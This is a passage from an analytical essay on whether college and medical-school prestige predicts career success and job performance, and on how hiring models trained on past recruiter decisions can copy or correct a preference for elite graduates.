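The effect on average income rank was only 1.2 points and could be due to chance. Chetty told a reporter that the school "matters a little but not a ton" for becoming a well-paid professional (Shin, 2023, *Attending an Ivy Plus college doesn't guarantee a higher salary*). Average rank can barely change even when more students reach the top 1%. Suppose that attending raises the income of five students in every 100 from $130,000 to $300,000 at age 33 and changes nothing for the others. The share in the top 1% rises by five percentage points, but the average rank rises by less than 0.2 points and the share in the top quarter doesn't change,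 because all five were already above the 95th percentile for their age. Average income would rise by $8,500, but the researchers averaged ranks and logarithms of earnings, which give much less weight to very high incomes.

### Which applicants did well later

Chetty and colleagues also used the admissions files to study which applicants did well, adjusting for the college they attended. Applicants with high academic ratings were 3.6 percentage points more likely than others to reach the top 1%, 6.7 points more likely to attend an elite graduate school and 7.3 points more likely to work at a prestigious firm. Test scores also predicted success, even among applicants with the same high school grades. Grades predicted almost nothing unless the researchers compared students from the same high school, perhaps because schools grade differently.

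The factors that favoured rich applicants did not predict greater success. Non-academic ratings were unrelated to reaching the top 1% of earners, attending an elite graduate school or joining a prestigious firm. Legacies were 1.1 percentage points less likely than others to reach the top 1%. Recruited athletes initially appeared 2.5 points more likely to reach it, but the colleges that had recruited them accounted for 2.3 of those points. Athletes were also less likely than others to attend elite graduate schools or join prestigious firms.

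Selection may account for some of these results, because the analysis left out applicants whom the colleges had rejected outright. A legacy may have reached the waiting list with a weak application that would have gotten anyone else rejected. Legacies would then look worse in the data than they would among all applicants, and the same could be true of people with impressive hobbies. Academic ratings predicted success despite the same kind of bias.

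The researchers estimated what would happen if the colleges removed all three advantages and filled the places with students who had similar test scores. The share of students from outside the richest 5% of families would rise by 8.8 percentage points, and graduates would do about as well as before. They assumed that applicants would not change their behaviour and that the colleges would help their students as much as they do now. The second assumption could be wrong, because rich classmates may be part of what makes the colleges useful.

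### Dale and Krueger's comparison

For two decades, the best-known evidence seemed to show that attending an elite college made little difference to earnings. In 2002, the economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared students who got into similar sets of colleges but chose to attend different ones. They reasoned that students whom admissions officers had judged alike probably had similar prospects. Attending a more selective college made almost no difference to average earnings, except for students from poor families. A follow-up in 2014 reached the same conclusion.

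Chetty and colleagues repeated this comparison with their own data and found the same negligible effect on average earnings. But students who chose an Ivy-Plus college over a flagship were 4.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top 1% and 13 percentage points more likely to join a prestigious firm, close to the waiting-list estimates. The older work measured only average earnings and ranked colleges by their students' average SAT scores, which poorly predict how much a highly selective college raises earnings.

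Comparing students who chose between offers has a weakness, because they choose for their own reasons. Someone confident of success may take the cheaper place, which would make the expensive college look less useful than it is. The waiting-list method avoids this problem but assumes that the colleges value the same hidden qualities. The two methods give similar answers, so a serious error in either is less likely.

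Poor students gain more from admission because those whom the Ivy-Plus colleges reject tend to end up at weaker colleges. Chetty and colleagues found that attending an Ivy-Plus college rather than a flagship helped rich and poor students about equally. That finding counts against the argument in Slow Boring's *Harvard will never be an engine of social mobility* that students from prominent families gain nothing from a famous college because they already have the connections.

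### Elite graduate degrees

Some applicants' only elite degree is from graduate school. College counsellors often advise students to save money on a first degree and take a prestigious second one. Hersch (2019) tested this advice in *Catching up Is Hard to Do*, using surveys of 456,861 American college graduates conducted between 2003 and 2017. Graduates of unselective colleges rarely got an elite graduate degree. Those who did were paid substantially less than people with elite degrees at both levels, even after Hersch adjusted for parents' education, occupation and other characteristics.

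An employer might conclude that the first college indicates something about ability that the graduate school does not. Hersch had no test scores or grades to check this, and relied on the argument that elite programmes hold all applicants to common standards. But two groups that meet the same minimum may still differ on average, because one may be far above it. Family background could also explain part of the difference. Among graduates of private research universities, 22% had a father with a professional degree or doctorate, compared with under 6% at the least selective group of colleges. The surveys did not record parents' income or wealth.

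Graduates of elite colleges may also have earned more because employers preferred them. Hersch cites Rivera's finding that the highest-paying law and business employers recruit mainly from the most selective programmes. A model trained on earnings would then give the name of an elite undergraduate college a positive weight even if graduates of the same law school all did equally good work.

### Career success as a training label

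A developer who cannot get performance ratings may instead train a hiring model on career success, such as high pay or a job at a well-known firm. The Ivy-Plus results show how such a model can confirm the preferences that produced its data. Chetty and colleagues compared the share of Ivy-Plus students working at each firm with the share of flagship students, adjusted for pay, and classed the firms with the highest ratios as prestigious. They left out each student's own college to avoid an automatic link. A firm that recruits only on Ivy-Plus campuses would still qualify, regardless of how well its recruits worked. The predicted chance of reaching the top 1% also depends on who hired the graduate at 25.

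At the estimated rates, 245 of 1,000 Ivy-Plus students would join prestigious firms, compared with 80 of 1,000 equally promising students who attended a flagship. A model trained to predict who joins such a firm would estimate the odds as 3.7 times as high for the Ivy-Plus students. If the firms then filled the same 325 places using only the model's score, every place would go to an Ivy-Plus student. A model retrained on the new data would treat an Ivy-Plus college as a requirement, even though nobody had measured how well anyone did the job.

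Some of the advantage may be real skill, because students admitted from the waiting list got the college's teaching and classmates as well as its name. Their advantage in reaching the top 1% was near zero at age 25 and grew steadily until 33, whereas in Chile the premium for a prestigious university shrank as employers learned about their workers. The growth in the waiting-list students' advantage could come from skills, connections, a first job that leads to better ones, or years spent in graduate school. Tax records do not measure job performance, so they cannot show how much of the advantage is skill.

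### What the name reveals, and how it changes

An Ivy-Plus degree is good but imprecise evidence of academic ability. About 60% of Ivy-Plus students had SAT scores of 1400 or above, or the ACT equivalent, and about a fifth scored below 1300. Lacking the degree is weaker evidence of low ability, especially for middle-class applicants. Among students at the 99th percentile of test scores, 90% of those from middle-class families attended other colleges, compared with fewer than 70% of those from the richest families. A single penalty for lacking an Ivy-Plus degree would therefore lead to differential prediction by family income.

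What a college's name indicates about a graduate also depends on the college's admission rules. Most of these students applied when selective colleges required a test score. Under a test-optional policy, applicants decide whether to submit one. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) found that test scores predicted first-year college grades four times better than high school grades did. The scores also did not underpredict the grades of disadvantaged students. A college that sees fewer scores therefore has less information for choosing among applicants.

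Suppose a college accepts the top tenth of applicants on its own overall rating. If that rating correlates 0.6 with ability, the accepted students' average ability will be about 1.05 standard deviations above the applicant average. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the gap shrinks to 0.70. The college still rejects nine applicants in ten and looks just as exclusive, but an employer can infer less from its name about a graduate's ability. The effect could be smaller in practice, because many strong applicants would still submit their scores.

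Employers may be slow to notice such a change. Recruiters in Japan hardly changed their ratings when they learned how many students a more selective university had admitted on recommendation. If American recruiters behave similarly, they will keep treating an Ivy-Plus degree as they did when every applicant submitted a score, and so will a hiring model trained on earlier entrants. The model's developers could test whether the college's name predicts performance equally well for people who entered under each policy, but only once enough of the newer graduates have a work record.

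## Medical school rank and patient outcomes

Medicine has measures of performance that don't depend on pay or on a supervisor's opinion. Hospitals record whether a doctor's patients died, whether they were readmitted and how much their treatment cost. These outcomes also depend on how ill the patients already were, which varies from doctor to doctor.

Family doctors may send difficult cases to the most highly regarded specialists, which can make better doctors look worse when overall death rates are compared. Suppose an ordinary doctor loses 5% of mildly ill patients and 25% of severely ill ones, while a better doctor loses 4.5% and 22.5%. If 60% of the better doctor's patients are severely ill, compared with 30% of the ordinary doctor's, the better doctor's overall death rate is 15.3% and the ordinary doctor's is 11%. Researchers can adjust for age and diagnosis, but family doctors often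 know things about their patients that no database contains. A fair test therefore needs patients who reach their doctors more or less by chance.

### Two training programmes in one hospital

Doyle, Ewer and Wagner (2010), in *Returns to Physician Human Capital*, studied a US Department of Veterans Affairs hospital to which two medical schools send teams. Since the 1950s, the hospital has assigned patients to one team or the other almost at random, based on whether the last digit of their social security number is odd or even. Both teams use the same nurses, laboratories and specialist consultants. The data cover nearly 30,000 patients and more than 72,000 hospital stays between 1993 and 2006.

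One of the two schools is near the top of the national rankings and the other is near the middle. About 30% of the residents (doctors in specialist training) in the higher-ranked programme had attended a top-10 medical school, compared with 3% in the other. Nearly all of the residents in the higher-ranked programme passed the national internal medicine exam at the first attempt, compared with about 85% in the lower-ranked one. In surgery, the pass rates were 85% and 60%.

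Their patients nonetheless did about equally well.

| Outcome | Average for all patients | Difference with the lower-ranked team (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 6.4% | −0.1 | – |
| Death within one year | 24% | −0.7 | −1.55 to +0.16 |
| Death within five years | 51% | −0.3 | −1.62 to +1.06 |
| Readmission within one year | 43% | +0.6 | – |

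The interval for one-year deaths nearly excludes any benefit from the higher-ranked team, which saved at most about one or two more patients in every 1,000.

Stays with the higher-ranked team cost about 10% less, a difference of roughly $1,000 per stay. They were 20 to 25% shorter for serious conditions such as heart failure and pneumonia, but no shorter for the least dangerous quarter of diagnoses. The lower-ranked team ordered tests for 73% of its patients, compared with 68% for the higher-ranked team, and took longer to order the first one. Residents earn similar wages across programmes, so the hospital did not pay more for the higher-ranked team's residents.

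Doyle and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this result. The extra tests may have been unnecessary, so the lower-ranked team could have saved money without harming patients. Or its doctors may have needed more information to make equally good decisions. The second explanation fits the finding that the gap was widest in complicated cases. It also implies that the higher-ranked team's doctors were more skilled and that the lower-ranked team compensated by using more time and tests.

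The study compares whole teams, including the senior doctors who supervised the residents, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one doctor's medical school. The lower-ranked teams also had two first-year residents each instead of one, though differences in workload seemed too small to explain the gap in costs. The study covers only two programmes. Doyle and colleagues describe a 1980s experiment that randomly assigned patients to two medical schools' programmes and found little difference in testing, but it had only 119 patients and left out those who received no tests.

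### A million emergency admissions

In a much larger study, *Association between physician US News & World Report medical school ranking*, Tsugawa, Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) analysed 996,212 emergency admissions of patients aged 65 or older across the United States between 2011 and 2015, treated by 30,322 general internists. They compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the characteristics of patients and doctors. As a check, they repeated the analysis for hospitalists, who treat only hospital inpatients and work in shifts. Patients get whichever hospitalist is on duty when they arrive, so the work schedule assigns them to doctors roughly at random, as the social security number did in the veterans' hospital.

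*US News & World Report* ranked medical schools separately for primary care and for research. Under the primary care ranking, 15.7% of patients treated by graduates of top-10 schools returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 16.1% for schools ranked 50th or lower, a difference of 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.8), or one patient in 250. Spending on doctors' services was $1,029 per admission for graduates of top-10 schools and $1,066 for the lower-ranked group, a difference of $36 before rounding (interval $20 to $52). Death rates within 30 days did not differ. Under the research ranking, only the small difference in spending remained. The results for hospitalists were similar.

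Carolyn Crist reported for Reuters Health that nearly 11% of the patients in the study died within 30 days. The margin of error for deaths was probably about 0.3 percentage points, judging by the interval for readmissions, so the study could have missed a difference of two or three deaths per 1,000 patients. Tsugawa told Crist that the rankings don't account for how well a school's graduates perform. They reflect reputation, research, and the grades and test scores of entrants. *US News* has since replaced the numbered ranks with four tiers (Mayo Clinic, 2026), so a developer using the current ratings would have an even cruder measure.

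When Tsugawa and colleagues compared doctors without matching them by hospital, graduates of top schools had lower mortality, fewer readmissions and lower costs. In *Does Your Medical School Influence Whether Your Patients Live or Die?*, the surgeon Chuck Dinerstein reports that the researchers attributed these differences to which doctors each hospital hires, but he thinks that good hospitals make their doctors better. If so, a graduate of a top school would lose much of the apparent advantage by moving to an ordinary hospital, and a hiring model trained on doctors from many hospitals would attribute the hospital's effect to the school.

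Comparing doctors within a hospital removes this problem, but the result may be distorted if hospitals demand more of applicants from obscure schools. This objection applies less to the veterans' hospital, because each programme chose its own residents and the two groups of residents still had very different exam results. Patients of the higher-ranked team were no more likely to survive than those of the other team.

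### Opioid prescribing

Prescribing habits differ much more between graduates of different schools than patient outcomes do. Schnell and Currie (2017), in *Addressing the Opioid Epidemic*, matched medical schools' research rankings to opioid prescriptions written by 742,297 American doctors between 2006 and 2014. General practitioners who had trained at Harvard, the top-ranked school, wrote an average of 180 opioid prescriptions a year, compared with nearly 550 for those from the lowest-ranked schools.

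Much of this gap reflects where doctors work and what they do. Graduates of top schools tend to practise in more urban, better-educated places, where fewer patients may need strong painkillers. Schnell and Currie therefore estimated

*Y*<sub>itc</sub> = *β* Rank<sub>i</sub> + *δ* Specialty<sub>i</sub> + *α*<sub>c</sub> + *γ*<sub>t</sub> + *e*<sub>itc</sub>

where *Y* is the number of opioid prescriptions that doctor *i* in county *c* wrote in year *t*. The terms *α* and *γ* absorb whatever affects all doctors in a county or a year, so *β* reflects differences between doctors of the same specialty in the same county. On this comparison, doctors from the lowest-ranked schools wrote about 33 more prescriptions a year than those from the highest-ranked ones. Among GPs, the difference was about 70, roughly a fifth of the raw gap. It shrank further, but did not disappear, among doctors at the same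 practice address.

The paper claims that if all GPs had prescribed like Harvard graduates, there would have been 56.5% fewer opioid prescriptions and 8.5% fewer deaths. But the 56.5% is the raw difference between the Harvard graduates' average of 180 prescriptions and the overall GP average of 414. Most of the raw gap disappears when doctors are compared within the same specialty and county, so the true effect would probably be far smaller.

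Schnell and Currie argue that training causes at least part of the remaining gap. In pain medicine, anaesthesiology and rehabilitation medicine, where doctors learn about opioids after medical school, the school's rank made almost no difference. The gap was also smaller among recent graduates. If it came from the kind of student top schools select, it should have grown, because those schools had become harder to get into.

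The prescription records did not include the number of patients each doctor saw or the strength of the pills. A doctor who writes fewer prescriptions may leave some patients in pain, so a low count does not always mean good care.

A later study, Ly (2019), found no clear relation between medical school rank and opioid prescribing. It followed 93,739 Medicare patients with new low back pain who had taken no opioids in the previous year, and compared primary care doctors within the same ZIP code. About 9% of the patients received an opioid. Patients whose doctors had attended schools ranked 81st to 92nd were 0.3 percentage points more likely to receive one than patients of top-10 graduates, with an interval from 0.9 points less likely to 1.4 points more likely.

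Ly suggests that the results may differ because this study looked at one complaint in older patients, counted outcomes per patient and adjusted for patients' health. Differences in how many patients each doctor sees are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Schnell and Currie found a similar pattern in prescriptions per Medicare patient. Another possibility is that doctors from different schools start patients on opioids equally often but differ in how long they keep prescribing them. Ly's patients were all new to the drugs, whereas a GP's yearly total includes repeat prescriptions for people who have taken them for years.

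### Valid for which outcome?

A medical school's rank is therefore close to useless for predicting whether patients survive, slightly useful for predicting what their care costs, and possibly useful for predicting some prescribing habits. Calling it a valid predictor of "performance" would hide these differences. The standing of an applicant's training programme would probably improve a hospital's hiring model if the model were trained to predict cost per stay, but probably not if it were trained to predict patient survival.

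Which team did better in the veterans' hospital depends on the criterion. The lower-ranked team's patients had a one-year death rate 0.7 percentage points lower, though the difference could easily be chance. If the team did cause that reduction, its approach, at about $1,000 more per stay, would cost some $140,000 for each additional patient alive after a year. A patient and an administrator with a fixed budget might therefore rank the two teams differently.

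Doyle and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Hartz and others, which found that surgeons from prestigious training programmes were more likely to be named a "best doctor" in surveys of other doctors, although training at such a programme was unrelated to patients' deaths. A researcher who judged surgeons by these surveys would have concluded that prestige predicts good surgery.

Survival is also hard for a credential to predict because individual doctors have limited influence on it. Goodwin, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients*, studied 1,099 hospitalists in Texas. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that length of stay differed clearly between doctors, but 30-day deaths and readmissions varied very little.

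Death rates could fail to reveal a real relation between school rank and skill, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the true death rates of doctors' patients have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that school rank correlates 0.3 with them, about as strongly as ability tests correlate with job performance. Two groups of doctors whose schools are two standard deviations apart in rank would then differ by 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 points, which is about the margin of error in a study of a million admissions. Finding no difference in deaths therefore shows that rank matters little to patients' survival, but it is weaker evidence that graduates of different schools are equally skilled.

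### Licensing and common training

Doctors are also more alike than people in most occupations because all must pass licensing exams and complete years of supervised training. Dinerstein reports that Tsugawa and colleagues suggested national standards may be strict enough to make every school's graduates competent. The head of the association of Australian and New Zealand medical schools told the limbic, a medical news site, that strong accreditation has the same effect there and that a school's status plays no part in hiring.

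A minimum standard narrows the gap between schools because it excludes more people from the weaker one. If two schools' graduates differed in average ability by half a standard deviation, and the licensing exam failed anyone more than one standard deviation below the weaker school's average, it would fail 16% of that school's graduates and 7% of the other's. Among those who passed, the gap would be 0.35 standard deviations rather than 0.50. The results for pain specialists suggest that later training can narrow it further. In the veterans' hospital, the gap in length of stay was about 7% in June, when residents were most experienced. It was about five percentage points larger in July, when new residents started, though this change could be due to chance.

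American doctors attend either conventional (allopathic) medical schools or osteopathic ones, which *US News* left unranked in Schnell and Currie's data. *Comparison of Outcomes for Patients Treated by Allopathic vs Osteopathic Surgeons* used Medicare claims from 2016 to 2019 for the 14 most common operations. The two groups' patients had similar death rates, readmissions and lengths of stay, according to Healio's *Surgeons trained in allopathic vs. osteopathic schools achieve similar clinical outcomes* (2024). Despite common standards, osteopathic doctors wrote more opioid prescriptions than other doctors of the same specialty in the same county.

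The narrow range of ability among licensed doctors doesn't distort the findings for a hospital, because it can only hire people with a licence. An employer of analysts or salespeople chooses from a wider pool, including people whom a professional exam would have excluded. University name may therefore predict an applicant's skill better than medical school rank predicts a doctor's, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from the medical results. Such an employer also has fewer safeguards if it hires the wrong person. A resident who is unsure can order another test or ask a consultant, while a weak analyst working alone may get the answer wrong.

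## A résumé algorithm tested on software engineering applicants

Most firms that build a hiring model have only records of their own hiring decisions to train it on, and these may be biased towards famous universities. Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a model trained on such records seems to have corrected some of that bias. A large multinational company let the model overrule its recruiters on some applicants for a software engineering job, and graduates of non-elite colleges were among those who benefited.

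### How the company built the model

A recruiter at the company read each application first. Applicants who passed had a phone interview, then several meetings of about an hour each with current employees, who mostly chose their own questions. The company made an offer to everyone who passed, because it could not find enough good programmers.

The developers trained the model on several hundred thousand applications for the same job from the previous four years, with more than a million variables for each. Some variables described education (institutions, degrees, majors, awards and grades) or work experience (former employers and job titles). Others recorded the skills that applicants listed and how often they used each remaining word. The software merged related words, so "swimmer" and "swimming" both counted as "swim". A verb such as "served" or "directed" could raise an applicant's score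 if successful applicants had used it more often than unsuccessful ones. The data generally left out names and demographic details. The developers calculated the weights with two standard methods, the lasso (a regression that sets most weights to zero) and support vector machines (which find the boundary that best separates successes from failures).

The training label was whether the applicant had received an offer, so someone whom a recruiter had rejected on paper counted as a failure, just like someone who had failed the interviews. A predicted chance of 10% could mean a 25% chance of getting an interview and a 40% chance of passing it. Cowgill calls this approach "econometrically naive" because it mixes the recruiters' preferences with the applicants' abilities. The model's only input was the résumé, which recruiters also had, and recruiters could look up an unfamiliar college online.

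### The coin flip

To find out how rejected applicants would have performed, the company had to interview some people its recruiters would have turned down. Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company chose that threshold because its staff could manage the extra interviews. The 800 made up 2% of applicants but about 30% of hires from the pool.

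The company randomly gave each of the 800 a 50% chance of a guaranteed interview. Recruiters decided whether to interview the rest, and they handled everyone below the threshold as usual. The company's database recorded the guaranteed interviews as if a recruiter had chosen them, so interviewers did not know how a candidate had been selected.

Recruiters interviewed about 50% of the tails group. In the heads group, about 80% had an interview. The remaining 20% of each group withdrew, usually because they had taken another job. The 30-point difference represents people whom the recruiters would have rejected, most often for a supposed lack of qualifications. Cowgill estimated how well these people did with an instrumental-variable method, which uses the coin flip to isolate them:

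pass rate of candidates recruiters would reject = (offer rate in heads group − offer rate in tails group) / (interview rate in heads group − interview rate in tails group)

With 400 people in each group, the heads group had about 320 interviews and the tails group 200. If the heads group received 44 more offers, those offers must have come from the 120 extra interviews, a pass rate of 37%. This assumes that the coin flip affected offers only by getting people interviews, and that one candidate's success did not take a place from another, which is plausible at a company with no fixed number of openings.

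### Interviews, offers and code

These candidates had an estimated pass rate of 37%. Cowgill reports that they were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the recruiters and the model had selected. This could mean 14% or 14 percentage points, so the pass rate of the jointly selected candidates could be 32% or 23%. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives the 37% a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so chance could explain the advantage on either reading. The result still suggests that recruiters were rejecting people who did at least roughly as well as those they accepted.

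Candidates whom the recruiters would have rejected were also more likely to accept an offer. The abstract gives the difference as 18%, while the results section gives an acceptance rate of 87%, "about 15% higher" than the control group's. The control group's rate was therefore between 69% and 76%, depending on how these figures are read. The same candidates were 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when they negotiated their salaries. Other employers had probably overlooked them for similar reasons. In that case, the company would lose part of its advantage if its competitors adopted the same kind of model.

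Once hired, these people added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day than colleagues whom recruiters had picked. Lines of code are a crude measure, because a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines and some projects need more code than others. But the company did not reward employees for writing more lines, and colleagues reviewed every contribution, so padding was unlikely. The small number of hires is a bigger problem. With 44 extra offers and an acceptance rate of 87%, the estimate depends on fewer than 40 people, and the average for a group that small has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations.

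Code output matters because it is the only one of these outcomes that did not depend on an interviewer's opinion or a candidate's other options. The experiment concealed how candidates had been selected, but its design did not hide their résumés from interviewers. An interviewer who respected famous universities could still have favoured their graduates, in which case graduates of other colleges were better than their pass rate suggests. But the developers had trained the model on the verdicts of interviewers at the same company, so it may just have learned to select people those interviewers liked. Interviewers rated the model's candidates higher on cultural fit and leadership, but no higher on general aptitude. Since unstructured interviews predict performance poorly, a high pass rate is limited evidence of skill.

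The company also told recruiters that the algorithm had suggested interviewing the candidates in the heads group, then asked whether they agreed. They agreed on 85% of the candidates who had not withdrawn. Without that information, recruiters approved only about 60% of comparable candidates. Their ratings of the candidates, on a scale of 1 to 5, predicted who would pass the interviews, but added no predictive power once Cowgill took the model's score into account. The recruiters already knew the algorithm's suggestion when they gave these ratings, so the ratings were not independent of it. Telling recruiters about the algorithm is also hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that rank-and-file recruiters did not know it existed.

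### Missing results for non-elite colleges

According to the abstract, the gains came from "non-traditional" candidates, particularly graduates of non-elite colleges and people without a referral, previous experience or typical credentials. The introduction also lists women, racial minorities and people who had not worked for competitors. But the section for each group's results contains only a heading. The draft does not report which colleges counted as elite, how many of the extra hires came from non-elite colleges, or how much code those hires wrote.

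The draft also lacks the tables it cites, and several comparisons read "X%" in place of a figure. One missing figure is the pass rate of applicants whom recruiters chose although the model had scored them below 10%. Cowgill describes this group as the relevant benchmark for most comparisons between two ways of selecting people. Without its pass rate, a reader can't tell how much the company would gain by replacing the recruiters' choices with the model's. An earlier CV of Cowgill's lists the study as a working paper, but the May 2026 version does not list it as published, under review or in progress.

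The claim about non-elite colleges is therefore Cowgill's summary of results that the draft does not show. It is more plausible given his report that a simple linear formula with a few variables could reproduce 70 to 90% of the model's benefit, although developers might need to build the large model first to find the right weights. If so, recruiters mainly misjudged the importance of a few facts on the résumé, rather than missing subtle patterns among a million variables. The college could well be one of those facts, but the draft does not list them.

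Even complete results would come from one job in one place, at a company with years of data on several hundred thousand applicants. A smaller firm could not train a model in the same way. A firm with a fixed number of openings would also have to reject someone for each additional person it hired, so its benefit would depend on how good the people it rejected were.

### Unequal bars

Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, use a test proposed by Gary Becker, in which an employer is biased against a group if the weakest people it accepts from that group are more productive than the weakest it accepts from another. The test was designed for cases such as sex discrimination, but they note that employers may also have a "pedigree bias" against non-elite colleges. Finding good candidates among those a firm rejects does not in itself show this bias, because every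 selection method misses some good people.

In a hypothetical example, recruiters interview graduates of elite colleges who have at least a 20% chance of passing, but require a 40% chance from everyone else. The weakest interviewees from elite colleges pass 20% of the time, while applicants from other colleges who narrowly miss an interview would have passed almost 40% of the time. Moving 100 interviews from the first group to the second would lead to nearly 20 more offers.

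The average pass rates of the two groups could hide this. If three elite interviewees have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of passing, their average is 50%. If three interviewees from other colleges have a 40%, 45% and 50% chance, their average is 45%. A firm that compared these averages would be right that its elite interviewees were better on average, but wrong to conclude that this justified its preference, because it would still be wasting interviews on the weakest of them.

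This test is hard to apply to recruiters' decisions because recruiters usually record only whether they accepted an applicant, not how close the decision was. A model's scores make it easier, since a firm can compare people just above the threshold. The firm can also use random variation, such as the coin flip, to find people whose selection could have gone either way. Cowgill and Tucker caution that the test works only if the firm measures the right outcome. If the outcome is passing an interview and interviewers mark down graduates of non-elite colleges, the weakest interviewees from elite and non-elite colleges could pass at equal rates even though recruiters had set a higher bar for the non-elite graduates.

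### A feature's weight and its effect

A model that sets a higher bar for graduates of non-elite colleges can still help them if recruiters set an even higher one. In the invented example, suppose the firm replaces its recruiters with a model that interviews elite applicants who have at least a 20% chance of passing and other applicants who have at least a 28% chance. An auditor who looked inside the model would find a penalty for non-elite colleges. But applicants from those colleges with a 30% chance, whom the recruiters would have rejected, now get an interview.

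| Applicant | Chance of passing | Recruiters (bars of 20% and 40%) | Model (bars of 20% and 28%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite college | 22% | Interview | Interview |
| Non-elite college | 25% | Reject | Reject |
| Non-elite college | 30% | Reject | Interview |
| Non-elite college | 45% | Interview | Interview |

The weight on a feature shows how having it changes an applicant's chances under the model, but the effect of adopting the model also depends on how the previous method treated the same people. Adopting a model can therefore hurt applicants who have a feature with a positive weight. If recruiters lower the required score by 15 points for applicants with a referral and the model lowers it by only 5, referred applicants will lose interviews when the model replaces the recruiters.

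Cowgill reports that weights and effects in the experiment often had opposite signs, but the section meant to present them is empty. Even without that evidence, the definitions imply that the signs can differ, so knowing whether a model uses the university's name does not show who gains when a firm adopts the model.

Cowgill and Tucker conclude that regulators should judge algorithms by their outcomes rather than their inputs. But a model's weights can reveal unfairness that a comparison with recruiters would miss. In the table, the model still rejects a non-elite applicant with a 25% chance of passing and interviews an elite one with a 22% chance. The rejected applicant has a reasonable complaint even if the recruiters were worse. A firm can also inspect a model's weights before using it, but can measure outcomes only after the model has affected real applicants.

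### How inconsistent recruiters can correct a model

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) argues that a model trained on biased human decisions could be less biased than the people who made them because those decisions are also inconsistent. A recruiter's mood may vary with the weather or a football result, and different recruiters have different tastes. Some applicants from a disfavoured group therefore get an interview by luck, and their results show how well others like them might have done.

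In the theory, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two kinds of applicant for a single interview. Let *p*<sub>E</sub> be the chance that the applicant from an elite college would pass, *p*<sub>N</sub> the higher chance that the other applicant would pass, and *q* the share of interviews that go to the second kind. The data record only offers, so a model with enough data predicts success rates of (1 − *q*)*p*<sub>E</sub> and *q* *p*<sub>N</sub>. It ranks the better applicant first only if

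*q* > *p*<sub>E</sub> / (*p*<sub>E</sub> + *p*<sub>N</sub>)

Suppose an elite applicant has a 25% chance of getting an offer if chosen, and a non-elite applicant has a 35% chance. Recruiters who require at least a 20% chance from elite applicants and 40% from non-elite applicants would always choose the elite one if they were consistent. The table shows how many offers result from 100 such choices, depending on how often the recruiters depart from that preference. The last column shows how many offers would result if a model trained on those choices made the next 100.

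| Interviews for non-elite applicants | Offers to elite applicants | Offers to non-elite applicants | Total offers, recruiters | Total offers, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 7 | 27 | 25 |
| 45 | 13.75 | 15.75 | 29.5 | 35 |

If the recruiters are perfectly consistent, the model copies them exactly. When 20 interviews go to non-elite applicants, they receive too few offers to change the ranking, so the model always picks the elite applicant. It does worse than the recruiters, whose occasional inconsistency let some better applicants through. With 45 interviews, the model ranks the non-elite applicant first and does much better. It still underestimates the advantage of non-elite applicants, because the recorded offers suggest that they are 1.15 times as likely to succeed, when the true ratio is 1.4.

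The more likely non-elite applicants are to pass relative to elite ones, the smaller the share of interviews they need for the model to correct evaluators' bias and rank them first. In this example, they need about 42%. If their chance of passing were 50% and that of elite applicants 10%, they would need only 17%. At the firms Rivera studied, about a third of evaluators ignored prestige. If those evaluators always picked the better applicant, their colleagues always picked the elite one, and applications were assigned at random, a model trained on all the evaluators' decisions would correct the bias only where non-elite applicants were more than twice as likely to pass as elite ones.

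These thresholds are high partly because of the training label. If the developers recorded who had an interview and calculated offers per interview, they would find the true rates of 25% and 35%, even if non-elite applicants got only a small share of the interviews, as long as they got enough in total. But this works only if those applicants were chosen for interviews at random. If recruiters chose them for some strength that the data do not record, their offer rate would overstate how well the rest of the group would do.

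Inconsistent recruiters cannot fully compensate for biased interviewers. If interviewers failed more than about 29% of the non-elite candidates who deserved to pass, the recorded success rate of non-elite candidates would fall from 35% to below 25%. The model would then rank elite applicants first even if the recruiters had chosen at random. Cowgill proves more generally that enough bias in the recorded outcomes makes the model entrench the preference for elite applicants, however inconsistent the recruiters are.

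Standard measures of accuracy can also be misleading. When recruiters are perfectly consistent, one group in the example receives offers 25% of the time and the other never does, so a model can predict offers fairly well. When recruiters are inconsistent enough to be useful, the rates are about 14% and 16%, and the college hardly helps to predict who gets an offer. A developer looking for data that a model can fit closely may therefore choose a setting where the model will only copy the recruiters. Expert recruiters' decisions may also be worse training data than those of less experienced recruiters, if the experts are more consistent in their preferences.

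The results from the software company are compatible with this theory but do not test it directly. Even unbiased recruiters would make mistakes if they were inconsistent, and a model could raise the pass rate just by applying the same standard to everyone. To show that the model also corrected a bias against non-elite colleges, Cowgill would need results for graduates of those colleges and a measure of how inconsistently recruiters had treated them. According to the draft, the gains were largest for candidates whom recruiters had seldom selected and had judged inconsistently, but the section on the role of noise also contains only a heading.

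Recruiters sometimes interview, by chance, applicants they would usually reject. A model that replaces the recruiters ends these exceptions, so the firm may not notice if applicants from some college later improve. Recruiters' moods were an inefficient way to choose whom to try, because they did not direct interviews to the applicants the firm had most to learn about. A firm can instead reserve some interviews for applicants whose prospects are uncertain, an approach called exploration.

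## Two algorithms for a Fortune 500 firm's professional jobs

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared a screening model that uses exploration with a conventional model and with the recruiters at a Fortune 500 firm. The firm was hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. Interviews took skilled employees away from other work, so the firm had good reason to choose interviewees more carefully.

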